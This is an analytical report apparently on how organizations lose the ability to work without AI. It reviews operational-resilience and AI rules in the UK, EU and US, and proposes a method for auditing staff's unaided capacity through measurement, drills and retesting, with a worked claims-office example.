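Some companies have themselves linked staff cuts to AI. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, notes that Amazon's chief executive expected AI to reduce its corporate workforce and that Salesforce said it needed fewer new engineers and customer service staff. Rohde accepts that these statements do not prove AI is replacing workers one for one. They are also managers' plans and explanations, and managers may prefer to credit new technology for cuts they would have made anyway.

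These sources count employees and written procedures but don't measure how much work a company could do without its AI, or how well, so they only partly answer the central question. Tested shutdown procedures seem rare. Most experienced staff remain, but companies are hiring fewer of the people who would replace them.

### Keeping output while losing the ability to recover

Rohde argues that a company can keep up its output while losing the capacity to recover from a failure. In his account, AI produces work that looks as good as a person's, and managers conclude that it has replaced the person's ability as well as their output. They hire fewer people and depend more on the supplier. The company slowly loses the people who know why its systems work as they do, and it trains fewer newcomers to replace them. Managers see the savings immediately but don't discover the loss until something breaks.

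A bank's payment software may contain an odd-looking rule that an engineer added in 2014 to cope with one country's holidays. An AI can maintain the software for years without anyone remembering why the rule exists. If the AI is down when payments fail on a holiday, the bank needs somebody who knows about the rule or can work it out.

Rohde's paper is conceptual, and it cites METR's early-2025 finding that AI made programmers 19 percent slower, which METR now believes no longer holds. The argument about recovery does not depend on AI performing poorly. If anything, it is stronger when AI performs well, as in Gan and Gan's model.

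A company may not need to be able to recover on its own, because it could hire help when a problem arises, as AccComp did with its old supplier's consultants. For one company with an unusual problem, this may well be cheaper than maintaining rarely used skills for years. It works less well when a major model fails, because thousands of companies would need the same consultants in the same week.

Raymond and Dillon's results support the part of Rohde's argument about hiring, but nobody has shown that the same companies later become less able to recover. A direct test would compare the drop in output during a long AI outage at companies that have kept hiring and training people with the drop at similar companies that have not.

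Removing the AI does not restore lost skills, and Frimpong describes two other changes that also remain, one to workflows and one to data. A benefits office that used AI to rank applications may have rebuilt its forms, job roles and targets around the ranking. If it switches the AI off, caseworkers still have forms designed for the model, which may leave out questions a person would want to ask. Records also still contain the model's old classifications, which staff may go on treating as facts. An organization that reverts because it no longer trusts a model therefore has to find and recheck the model's past decisions while its staff are already short of time.

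### Withdrawing an unsafe model

A developer may withdraw a model because it discovers that the model is dangerous or because a government orders it to. Users who can work without the model or switch to another will lose little, but the withdrawal will harm those who can't, along with the patients, claimants and customers who depend on them. Anyone deciding whether to withdraw the model has to weigh that harm against the danger of leaving it on.

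The backlog gives a simple measure of part of this harm:

$$B = V(1 - s)T$$

Here $V$ is the normal number of cases a day, $s$ is the manual throughput share, and $T$ is the number of days until a replacement is working. A benefits office that handles 1,000 cases a day, with a share of 0.2 and a 30-day wait, would build up a backlog of 24,000 cases. If two weeks' notice let the office recall former staff and print forms, raising the share to 0.6, the backlog would be 12,000. The notice is worth giving if running the model for two more weeks would do less harm than delaying the 12,000 cases that the notice would keep out of the backlog.

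It makes sense to give notice before withdrawing a model when the danger builds slowly, as with subtly biased advice, but to withdraw it immediately when it could help someone cause a catastrophe next week. In that case, notice might even prompt an attacker to act sooner. The organizations that depend most on the model are therefore in the worst position when it is too dangerous to wait for them to prepare.

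Sienicki and Sienicki likewise treat dependence as an obstacle to shutdown. Frimpong proposes a protocol for retiring AI systems that requires an organization to preserve a record of the decisions the system influenced, investigate what went wrong, repair the damage, give people a way to contest decisions, and name somebody responsible for what remains. He expects organizations to adopt it only if regulators or public buyers enforce it and the law protects staff who report problems. These steps would help people harmed by a bad system, but an office that had to process the next day's claims by hand would also need staff and instructions in place before the system was withdrawn.

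When only their newest model is unsafe, developers can return users to an older one. This failover is much less disruptive than manual reversion, but the older model has to be safe and still available, and the supplier has to be able to run it. The fault at Anthropic on 3 September affected several generations of Claude at once. Failover also doesn't help if a government has lost confidence in the developer or wants to pause such systems altogether.

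Withdrawing a model is even harder when many organizations use it. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in April 2026, according to Nolan. If it had to withdraw every version of Claude, those customers would all look for another model or for temporary staff at once. They could not count on one another for help, just as the Irish hospitals could not when they all lost their computers together.

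A developer earns money for as long as a model stays on, and can also use its customers' dependence as an excuse to delay shutting it down, pointing to the hospitals and public offices that rely on it. In Emerson's terms, the customers' lack of alternatives gives the developer power over them, and here it also gives the developer some power over regulators. A regulator could test the excuse by asking for evidence of which customers provide essential services, how long each could manage without the model, and when each last tried.

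Customers have too little reason to prepare for model outages on their own. A company that keeps staff able to do the work by hand pays for all of their time and training, but part of the benefit goes to everyone else, because a model is easier to switch off when more of its customers can manage without it.

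## What regulators already require

When companies have too little reason to take a precaution, a regulator can require it. For manual reversion, the regulator could require a written plan, a test of the plan, or proof that people can still do the work. A benefits office with a binder of instructions has a plan. If its managers spend an afternoon talking through an outage, they have tested the plan in a limited way. The office has proof only if its current caseworkers decide a sample of claims without the software and somebody checks how many they finish and how many they get right.

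Airline regulators require pilots to show an examiner regularly that they can fly, which is close to proof. Rules for banks, hospitals and users of AI mostly require only plans and tests, and many of the tests cover getting computers running again.

### UK financial firms

*SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, a chapter of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook, took effect in March 2022. It applies to banks, insurers, payment companies and larger investment firms, among others. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, runs a parallel regime.

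Each firm must identify its important business services, those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or threaten the financial system. Sending customers' payments is a likely example. The firm sets an impact tolerance for each service and must be able to stay within it during a "severe but plausible" disruption, such as a major cyberattack or the failure of a cloud supplier. It must also document the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs, run tests, and fix the weaknesses it finds. The board approves a written self-assessment, and the firm keeps every version for at least six years in case the FCA asks for it.

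None of these rules mentions manual operation or staff skill. Each firm chooses how to stay within its tolerance, and whether manual work helps depends on how the firm defines that tolerance. Suppose a bank normally sends 20,000 payments a day, can send 1,000 by hand, and has decided that an outage may last no more than 24 hours. Working by hand will not restore normal service, so the bank will probably buy a standby system. But if the bank also limits how many urgent payments, such as wages and house purchases, may go unsent, sending 1,000 by hand could keep it within that limit. The FCA's guidance allows a firm to resume a degraded service when the benefits outweigh those of waiting for a full repair, which could permit this kind of fallback. Firms should also set tolerances with peak demand in mind, according to the guidance, which is sensible given what happened to Delta's crew schedulers.

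A firm that counts on manual work to stay within its tolerance breaks the rule if its staff can't do that work. The regime therefore implies a duty to keep the skill, but only for firms that choose to rely on manual work. The FCA accepts tests on paper, by simulation or on live systems, but a paper exercise can be thin evidence because managers can simply assume that the staff are competent. The scenarios the FCA suggests include the loss of key people, which would have covered the departure of AccComp's "key user". They don't include staff who are still at the firm but have forgotten how to do the job.

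Firms had until 31 March 2025 to complete their mapping and testing. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reviewed their self-assessments and reported good progress overall, but also that many firms would find it hard to stay within tolerance after a severe cyberattack or a major outage at a supplier. The investments it describes include protected data stores, backups that nobody can alter, and standby data centres, all for restoration or failover.

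The law firm HFW's *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on* summarizes the FCA's detailed findings. The FCA criticized firms that had mapped their technology but neglected other resources, including people. Some firms claimed they could recover from every scenario but showed no evidence that they had tested severe ones. Others reported few or no vulnerabilities, although they had little evidence that they had looked for them properly. The FCA also found too little planning for the loss of a firm's usual means of communication.

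The review does not give the number of firms with each fault, so it is unclear how common the faults are. It does show that firms can go through a testing regime without testing much. A supervisor who reads only the self-assessment may have trouble telling a firm with no weaknesses from one that has not looked for them.

### UK statements on AI suppliers

The FCA has said it does not intend to write rules specifically for AI, and that its operational resilience rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. A bank that uses a model to screen payments has to include it in its map of the service and test what happens when the model is unavailable.

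Shelby traces growing official concern about dependence on AI suppliers. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that reliance on a small number of model and infrastructure providers could put the whole financial system at risk. The FCA raised the same concern in its review of AI in retail finance, launched in January 2026. In May 2026 the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement about cyberattacks that use advanced AI. They urged firms to strengthen their oversight of suppliers and their ability to recover, but introduced no new rules.

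The Treasury can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators then supervise that supplier directly. In July 2026 Shelby reported that commentators expected major AI and cloud companies to be among those designated. Supervision should make the suppliers more dependable, but it does nothing to preserve their customers' ability to work without them. If Gan and Gan's model is right, more dependable suppliers could even weaken that ability.

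### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It specifies what firms must write down, and how often they must test it, in more detail than the UK rules do. It covers information and communication technology in general, including AI that supports a financial service.

Under Article 11, a firm must have a continuity policy and plans for responding to and recovering from technology failures, and must test the plans at least once a year. All but the smallest firms must include cyberattacks and a switch to backup systems (failover) in these tests, and Article 12 requires them to keep spare computing capacity. Articles 11 and 12 therefore emphasize failover, although a firm could include manual work in its plans. Article 26 requires firms selected by regulators to undergo a simulated attack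 by hired hackers at least every three years, but this tests how well they defend their systems.

A more detailed regulation under DORA, Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, comes closer to addressing manual reversion. Article 25 requires continuity tests to include procedures for checking that staff, suppliers and systems can respond adequately to the chosen scenarios. If the plan is for staff to approve loans by hand, a serious test would have them do it. But staff could also respond adequately by calling the right people and starting the backup system, and Article 25 sets no minimum for the quality or amount of manual work.

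Article 28 of DORA also requires firms to have an exit strategy for technology services that support critical or important functions. The strategy must allow for the supplier failing and for the service getting worse, so it covers a gradual decline like Claude Code's as well as a sudden outage. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house, and test the exit plan sufficiently.

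Those requirements would help a bank that had lost confidence in one AI supplier. They would help less if it had lost confidence in AI models generally, because both routes Article 28 describes normally lead to another automated system. A bank that brings its credit model in-house no longer depends on the supplier but may still have nobody who can assess a loan application without a model.

### US hospitals and the privacy law

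The Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires US hospitals to have a backup plan, a disaster recovery plan and an "emergency mode operation plan", as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.308 Administrative safeguards* (2021).

The rule's emergency plan requires a hospital to have procedures for continuing the critical business processes that protect the security of electronic health information. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2018) describes the plan in similar terms. The requirement covers how a hospital keeps unauthorized people out of its records during an outage, for instance, but not whether staff can keep treating patients on paper or whether a nurse can work out a dose without the usual software.

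Hospitals also have some room to avoid regular tests, because the Security Rule classes testing as "addressable". A hospital must periodically test its contingency plans if doing so is reasonable and appropriate. If it decides that testing is not, it must record why and take an equivalent measure where that is reasonable.

HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (January 2025) proposed a stricter version. Hospitals would have to rank their systems by importance and write procedures for restoring the critical ones within 72 hours. They would also have to test their contingency plans at least once a year, record the results, and revise the plans where appropriate. The proposal would make nearly all the "addressable" measures compulsory.

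HHS says many organizations have not done the planning the current rule requires and then could not fully recover from ransomware. It cites a large health system that had to shut down services at several locations after an attack and had difficulty restoring them. Among other things, investigators found signs of what HHS calls a "potential" failure to implement contingency plans.

The proposal would clearly improve testing, but it mainly aims to speed up restoration. The Irish health service needed more than four months to recover, so a hospital that aims to restore its systems within 72 hours still needs a way to treat patients if restoration takes longer. HHS would require hospitals to verify that technical controls on access to records keep working, but for emergency-mode operation it would only clarify that the procedures must be in writing. A hospital could include a day of paper charting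 in its yearly test, but it could probably also meet the requirement with an exercise for its IT department.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the expected date for finalizing the stricter version from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists it among its long-term actions. The law firm suspects that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. The existing rule remains in effect in the meantime.

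### Hospital drills

US hospitals that treat Medicare patients must also meet federal rules on emergency preparedness. Many demonstrate this through accreditation by the Joint Commission, a private body. The requirements in Joint Commission (2025) focus more on staff than those in the Security Rule. A hospital needs a continuity plan for its essential functions, including information technology. It must train new staff in emergency procedures, retrain everyone at least every two years, and have them demonstrate what they know in drills, written tests or question sessions.

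The hospital must also hold two exercises a year. In at least one, people must carry out an emergency response, while the other can be a tabletop discussion. The exercises should try to test the limits of what the hospital can handle. After each one, the hospital must write a report and identify improvements.

These requirements are useful, but the hospital chooses its scenarios from the emergencies it considers likely, so it could rehearse a train crash with many casualties instead of the loss of its electronic records. If it activates its emergency plan for a real flood, it may skip its next operations-based exercise, even if its computers worked throughout. Staff who know where to find the paper forms can pass a question session even if they have never had to write and check drug orders for a full ward.

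Official advice is closer to what the cases in Ireland and Israel suggest hospitals need. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert on cybersecurity in healthcare* (2023) urges hospitals to form a committee to plan for downtime and to prepare all staff to work through a cyberattack. The 2016 edition of the federal SAFER Guides, a set of checklists for using electronic records safely, went further by recommending that hospitals train clinicians to order and chart on paper and hold unannounced downtime drills at least once a year. Hospitals in Medicare's main programme for electronic records must attest each year that they have assessed themselves against the guides, but they do not have to follow every recommendation.

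In January 2026 the Joint Commission began using a new accreditation model that removed more than 700 requirements, according to Arnett, a journalist who covers hospital equipment. In June it introduced a voluntary certificate for hospitals that use AI responsibly. Becker's Hospital Review's *15 Joint Commission moves in 2026* (2026) describes the certificate as covering governance, safeguards, monitoring and education. The certificate would be a natural place to require that doctors and nurses sometimes work without the AI and that the hospital measure how well they do.

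### Stopping an AI system under EU law

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people for credit, sort job applications or help decide who receives public benefits. Many everyday uses of AI, including most coding assistants, fall outside this group.

Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and watch for their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard its output, decide not to use it, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and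 inform the supplier and the authorities.

Neither article expressly requires deployers to be able to do the work themselves after they stop the system. A benefits agency could appoint a well-trained overseer with full authority to switch off its claims software, yet have no caseworkers left to decide claims. The overseer would know that switching it off would leave thousands of people without money, and might hesitate even when the software was treating some of them unfairly.

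The competence that the EU AI Act requires of overseers arguably includes some ability to do the task themselves, since someone who can't assess a loan application unaided will struggle to recognize a bad credit score. But judging one doubtful case is much less work than deciding 500 cases a day. Articles 14 and 26 cover noticing a failure and having the authority to act on it. They don't cover the other things manual reversion depends on, such as enough staff, usable records and the stamina to continue for weeks.

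A regulator could argue that a deployer needs a fallback because the authority to stop a system is not real if stopping it would mean abandoning the service. Shelby similarly argues that oversight in general protects a service only if the human route has staff who can work without the AI. This is a reasonable reading of what oversight is for, but the text of the Act supports it only indirectly. Other laws may provide a firmer basis for requiring a fallback. For example, a public agency usually has a legal duty to decide claims, which still applies when its software fails.

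Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, mentions backup plans as one way to make a high-risk system resilient, but as part of "technical redundancy", which means switching to a backup system (failover). Article 27 requires public bodies and some other deployers to assess how a system might affect people's rights before they use it, and to describe what they will do if those risks occur. An agency could include its manual fallback in this assessment, but Article 27 does not require it to have one.

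These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Shelby points out that financial firms must prepare now for losing their AI, because DORA and the UK resilience rules already apply.

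### AI in US government agencies

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies should use AI. Its main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that serve as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum standards, unless they have a waiver.

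The memorandum also requires an appropriate fail-safe when practicable, to reduce the risk of significant harm. A fail-safe can stop a system without providing another way to deliver the service. People affected by a decision must be able to appeal and have a human review it where appropriate, so an agency needs some staff who can decide cases, though far fewer than it would need to replace the AI.

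The previous memorandum, M-24-10, required agencies to let people opt out of certain AI decisions in favour of a human alternative, where practicable, but M-25-21 dropped that requirement. If 5 percent of claimants had opted out, caseworkers would have stayed in practice by deciding those claims by hand.

Federal security standards require agencies to have contingency plans for their information systems and to test them. These plans may include manual processing, according to the NIST page on contingency planning, but the standards do not specify how much work staff must be able to do manually.

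| Rules | Written plan | Test | Proof that people can do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience | Yes, for staying within impact tolerances | Regular; may be on paper | Implied only where the firm relies on manual work |
| DORA | Yes, including exit plans | At least yearly | Staff must be able to respond to the scenario; no standard for manual work |
| HIPAA, current rule | Yes, mainly to protect data | "Addressable" | No |
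| HIPAA, proposed rule | Yes, with critical systems restored in 72 hours | At least yearly | No |
| US hospital emergency rules | Yes, for essential functions | Two exercises a year; hospital picks the scenarios | Knowledge of emergency procedures |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No manual fallback plan | Covers the AI system | Competence to oversee the AI |
| US agencies' AI, M-25-21 | Fail-safe where practicable | Covers the AI system | Training to operate the AI |

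## How to audit reversion capacity

Few of these rules require proof that people can do the work, so an organization that wants proof has to get it from an audit. The auditor first lists where each service depends on automation, decides with managers which manual skills are worth keeping, and sets a tolerance. The auditor then counts the available staff, measures how fast and how accurately they work unaided, runs a drill, reports the results, and repeats the test later. Several authors have proposed parts of this sequence, but none has tried all of it. Gan and Gan, for example, describe their way of measuring people as a set of proposed questions, not a validated checklist.

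In this hypothetical example, an insurance office receives 1,000 claims a day. AI software reads each claim, checks it against the policy and drafts a decision, and 30 staff review the drafts. With the AI, they can handle at most 1,100 claims a day.

### Listing what depends on AI

The auditor should start from the service, because the office's list of AI systems is probably incomplete. Shelby explains that AI often arrives inside a supplier's product, or a team adds it to a workflow without recording it in the firm's register. The auditor can find most of these systems by following one claim from the post room to the bank payment and asking at each step what staff would do if the software stopped. The auditor should also list what the manual route needs, such as policy records, forms and a way to pay people.

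Shelby then sorts the dependencies by two properties. Criticality is how badly an important service would suffer if the AI failed. Substitutability is how easily the firm could carry on without that AI, and it has three levels. An AI system is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or supplier in an acceptable time. It is degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form without AI, by hand or with fixed rules, and stay within its impact tolerance. If the firm can do neither, the system is irreducible. The two properties together give four tiers:

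| | The firm has an alternative | The firm has no alternative |
|---|---|---|
| High criticality | Tier 2: rehearse the fallback regularly | Tier 1: tell the board, plan an exit and try to create an alternative |
| Low criticality | Tier 4: ordinary monitoring | Tier 3: keep critical services from coming to rely on it |

One of Shelby's examples is a customer-service chatbot at a firm with a staffed call centre. The chatbot is in tier 2 as long as the call centre can take all the calls, but job cuts there could move it to tier 1 without anyone deciding to. A bank that replaces its payment-monitoring rules with a machine-learning model is in tier 1 if it has scrapped the rules. It could leave tier 1 by maintaining an up-to-date version of them. Several minor uses of one supplier's model can add up to a major dependence, so Shelby also assesses the supplier as a whole.

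The tier depends on whether the fallback is real. Under Shelby's rule, a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". A manual route counts only if the firm has staff for it who can still do the job without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. Otherwise he calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the AI as irreducible, regardless of how the register classifies it. The auditor therefore can't settle the tier from documents and may have to change it after the drill.

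Tier 2 of the matrix includes both services that could switch to a second AI supplier and services that staff could run by hand. Only those that staff could run by hand could continue if the firm gave up AI, so an auditor should record the two kinds of alternative separately. Shelby acknowledges that the ratings are qualitative, so two auditors might put the same system in different tiers.

### Choosing skills and setting a tolerance

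A manual skill is worth keeping if losing the service it supports would do serious harm before the organization could hire, train or borrow people with that skill. The claims office needs people who can read a policy, decide whether it covers the loss and work out the payment, but not people who remember the old rules for laying out letters. It also needs people who can recognize the AI's bad decisions, or nobody will know when to revert to manual work.

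The office then sets a tolerance for the work left undone. Suppose it decides that after five working days without AI, no more than 2,000 claims may be waiting, and that no urgent claim, such as one from a family whose house has flooded, may wait more than two days. Following Shelby, it also limits wrong decisions, because it could otherwise keep the backlog small by approving everything.

The payroll overstates how many staff can decide claims by hand, because some people will be on leave, some lack the authority to approve large payments, and others will have to answer more phone calls than usual. In the example, all 30 staff are available, which is optimistic. Managers assume that each can decide 12 claims a day by hand, because that was the average before the office bought the AI. That would be 360 claims a day, a manual throughput share of 36 percent.

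### Measuring unaided work

The auditor picks ten staff at random, switches off their AI and gives them a normal day's mix of past claims. They average 9 claims each. If the other 20 staff are similar, the office can decide 270 claims a day without AI, a share of 27 percent.

| | Assumed: 12 claims each | Measured: 9 claims each |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided per day | 360 | 270 |
| Manual throughput share | 36% | 27% |
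| Claims waiting after five days | 3,200 | 3,650 |
| Working days to clear them | 32 | 37 |
| Staff needed to keep the backlog to 2,000 | 50 | 67 |

The backlog grows by 730 claims a day, so it reaches 3,650 after a five-day outage. Once the AI returns, the office can handle 1,100 claims a day but still receives 1,000, which leaves capacity for 100 a day from the backlog. Clearing it takes about 37 working days, or more than seven weeks.

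To stay within its tolerance, the office can fall behind by at most 400 claims a day, so it must decide 600 by hand. That takes 67 people at 9 claims each. The wrong assumption about speed hardly changed the backlog, but it understated the staff needed by 17.

With its 30 staff, the office would have more than 2,000 claims waiting on the third day. If 200 of each day's claims are urgent, it could still meet its limit for urgent claims, because staff can decide all 200 and 70 others. But somebody would have to pick out the urgent claims without the AI, and the auditor should also test whether they can.

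Fast decisions are of little use if they are wrong. Gan and Gan recommend testing people on cases they have not seen, using correct answers established by independent experts. Where real errors are rare, the auditor can plant some in claims that experts have already checked. The test also has to include plenty of correct claims, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

A standard measure from signal detection theory combines the two kinds of mistake:

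$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims the reviewer flags by mistake. The function $z$ converts each percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 5 percent becomes −1.645. A reviewer who catches 50 percent of errors and flags 5 percent of correct claims has a $d'$ of 1.645. A reviewer who catches 79 percent and flags 20 percent has about the same $d'$, because this reviewer flags claims more readily but is no better at telling errors from correct claims.

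Small tests give imprecise results. With 100 faulty and 100 correct claims, Gan and Gan put the standard error of $d'$ at about 0.25. At the same 5 percent false-alarm rate, the first reviewer's true hit rate could be anywhere from about 31 to 69 percent. An auditor should therefore combine results from many staff and avoid ranking individuals.

A test made up of routine claims could overstate how well staff would cope without the AI. If the AI fails because it can't handle a new kind of claim, staff will have to process those claims themselves. Gan and Gan also advise scoring the AI alone on fresh cases. A falling score would reveal silent degradation before anyone reported a fault.

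Another test measures how people perform when the AI is running but wrong. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes recording each person's decision before and after they see the AI's advice. Suppose staff decide 70 of 100 claims correctly on their own, but only 50 after seeing wrong advice on all 100. Of their 50 mistakes, 20 came from deferring to the AI and 30 were their own.

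Liu applied such measures to five published studies with 1,074 participants. Wrong advice made people worse at judging art and diagnosing skin conditions. In the art study, those who best resisted wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right, so an auditor should test staff with both right and wrong advice. In a study of logical reasoning, a tutorial made people better at judging their own performance but did not change how well they did when the AI was wrong. Asking staff how confident they feel is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

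### Choosing a drill

Testing individuals does not show whether the whole office can switch to manual work. For that, an auditor can choose from several methods:

| Method | What it can miss | Cost | When it could do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Whether anyone can carry out the plan | A few days of the auditor's time | When managers take a good plan for a working fallback |
| Tabletop exercise | Speed, accuracy and missing materials | An afternoon for managers and key staff | When managers take a good discussion for a working fallback |
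| Announced drill | How ready people are on an ordinary day | Lost output and time to prepare | When urgent cases wait or nobody checks the manual decisions |
| Unannounced drill | Endurance, if the drill is short | Lost output, possibly at a bad moment | When staff think the emergency is real, or a real one starts |
| Random share of routine work without AI | The strain of losing everything at once | Slower work every day | When the AI prevents serious errors and nobody checks the unaided work |

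Document reviews and discussions are worth doing first because they take little effort and can show that a fallback will fail. For example, a review can reveal, without a drill, that the plan names a manager who left two years ago. But a good result from either method is almost no evidence of how many claims people can decide by hand.

A one-day drill without AI for the whole office would leave 730 claims waiting, and clearing them would take more than a week. The office could instead have three people work by hand each day. The other 27 can handle 990 claims with the AI and the three can decide 27, so the office would keep up with its daily 1,000. Rotating the three places would give everyone a manual day every two weeks. The office would still need an occasional larger drill, perhaps for half a day in a quiet month, to test how it copes when all 30 people need the same paper files.

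Surprise may affect an audit's results less than one would expect. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomized trial at 23 Danish public hospitals, all of which expected an inspection just before a scheduled meeting with inspectors. Inspectors came when expected at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12. The share of standards fully met was 0.6 percentage points lower in the surprise group, with an interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher.

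This result is weaker evidence against unannounced drills than it looks. Hospitals fell short on fewer than 4 percent of the standards, so an extra 2.5 percentage points would have been a large increase. Ehlers and colleagues also point out that the results would not be published or affect accreditation, so the hospitals that knew the date had little reason to prepare. In addition, the inspectors checked compliance with standards and did not make anyone work without computers. Managers have more to gain from preparing for an announced drill, since they can roster their fastest staff and print forms the day before.

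An unannounced drill can also go badly. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning of a missile attack to phones across the state. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) traces the alert to a surprise drill at a change of shift. The night supervisor chose that moment because it would be difficult. The incoming supervisor misunderstood which shift the drill was for and was not there to oversee it. The recorded message began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". One of the three officers on duty reportedly heard only that sentence and sent a real alert.

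The mistake was easy to make because officers sent test and live alerts from the same menu and saw the same confirmation question for both. Nobody else had to approve the alert. The agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert and took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same system. Wiley adds that other emergency agencies usually schedule their drills. Investigators had not been able to interview the officer, so the account of what the officer believed is second-hand.

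A drill that surprises staff is safer if their supervisors know the date, an observer can stop it, and staff work on copies of real cases so that no payment or alert goes out by accident. In a hospital, someone who is not taking part should still have access to the real records. Clinicians could chart on paper while that person keeps the electronic record up to date. This requires extra staff, but patients do not have to depend on an untested procedure. Hospitals should not hold such a drill when they are short of beds or nurses.

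Having staff do a random share of their routine work without AI is less artificial than a drill and keeps them in practice. In the claims office, a manual claim takes about four times as long as one done with AI. The office has enough spare capacity for roughly 32 manual claims a day, or about one per person. That would produce more than 600 a month, enough to compare their speed and error rates with those of AI-assisted claims. It is not known whether one claim a day is enough to maintain the skill.

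The method fails if people can choose which work to do unaided. METR had this problem when its programmers held back the tasks they most wanted to do with AI. It has since considered giving everyone a fixed set of tasks, or running shorter, more intense experiments with higher pay. Staff at the claims office don't choose which claims arrive, so the office can assign claims at random after they arrive, forbid swaps and count the unfinished ones.

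Switching off AI for a random share of cases would be wrong where nothing else protects people. If AI helps doctors find growths in the bowel, switching it off for randomly chosen patients could cause doctors to miss some. Clinicians could instead record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Singh and colleagues mention this among the ways institutions keep people engaged, along with AI-free settings and a minimum number of unaided cases before a person may use the AI. If a radiologist reads each scan before checking the AI's reading, the first reading measures unaided performance and the patient still benefits from the AI. This reduces the time the AI saves, and it doesn't test what happens when the images themselves are unavailable.

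### Reporting and retesting

A figure such as "27 percent" is hard to interpret without knowing how the auditor obtained it. Liu lists five things that the tester has to report: the task, the baseline, what went wrong with the AI, how long the observation lasted, and what else the tester recorded to explain the result. For the claims office, the auditor might report that ten randomly chosen staff spent one day deciding past claims without AI but with full access to policy records, and that the baseline was the whole office's normal 1,000 claims a day. A reader could then see that the test did not cover a cyberattack that also locked the records.

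Longer drills need daily figures because an average can hide improvement. If an office's share rises from 20 percent on Monday to 25, 27, 30 and finally 33 percent on Friday, it averages 27 percent, the same as an office that stays at 27 all week. The first office is relearning the work and would probably do better in a second week. Liu and colleagues also suggest measuring how long it takes to get a human expert onto a difficult case, which would show whether everyone is waiting for the same specialist.

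The auditor should repeat the test at regular intervals and whenever the office changes its AI or loses experienced staff. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes a simulation that switches the AI off from time to time and calculates a drift rate:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{Q_2 - Q_1}{\Delta t}$$

Here $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the scores without AI in two successive tests, and $\Delta t$ is the time between them. If staff decide 9 claims a day without AI in March and 8 in September, their output is falling by one claim a day every six months, and the office's share has fallen from 27 to 24 percent. The simulation also includes harder versions of familiar tasks and a changed mix of tasks, to separate routine competence from the ability to adapt. Its users are simulated, so its results illustrate the calculation but don't measure how fast real people lose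 skill.

The rules for US nuclear reactor operators are stricter. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. Operators who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming, and all operators take an operating test each year. Gan and Gan suggest that people who check automated work should also have minimum practice, supervised requalification and annual tests, with the minimum practice based on how many errors they need to catch. A claims office could do this on a smaller scale by having anyone who misses three manual days work beside a colleague for one day.

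Firms will train for the test once its result has consequences. This is harmless if the test resembles the work, because staff who practise deciding unfamiliar claims by hand learn the skill they would need in an outage. It becomes a problem if the auditor reuses the same 50 claims, lets managers choose who takes part or always holds the drill in the first week of June. Using new claims and choosing staff and dates at random makes it hard to prepare for the test without also preparing for an outage. A firm could still keep ten people well practised and let the other 20 forget how to do the work by hand. Random selection would expose this over several tests, though perhaps not in the first.

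### Who could do the audit

Internal auditors know the work and can test it often, but they answer to the managers who bought the AI and promised savings from it. The AI's supplier has an even stronger conflict of interest, because it gains when customers can't leave. An outside accreditor is more independent. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* reports that the Joint Commission has made unannounced visits to US hospitals since 2006 and that Australia now requires all its hospitals to have short-notice assessments, for example with 48 hours' notice. Inspectors who already arrive this way could ask a ward to spend an hour charting on paper. Financial regulators could ask for test results in the self-assessments firms already have to write, and a large customer could include a yearly test in its contract.

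Whoever runs the audit needs someone who can mark the answers. If the office has lost the skill, perhaps nobody there can tell a good manual decision from a bad one. Old claims that a court or an ombudsman has already settled solve part of this problem, and retired staff may be able to help with the rest. An organization should assemble a set of test cases before it adopts the AI, while it still has people who can agree on the answers.

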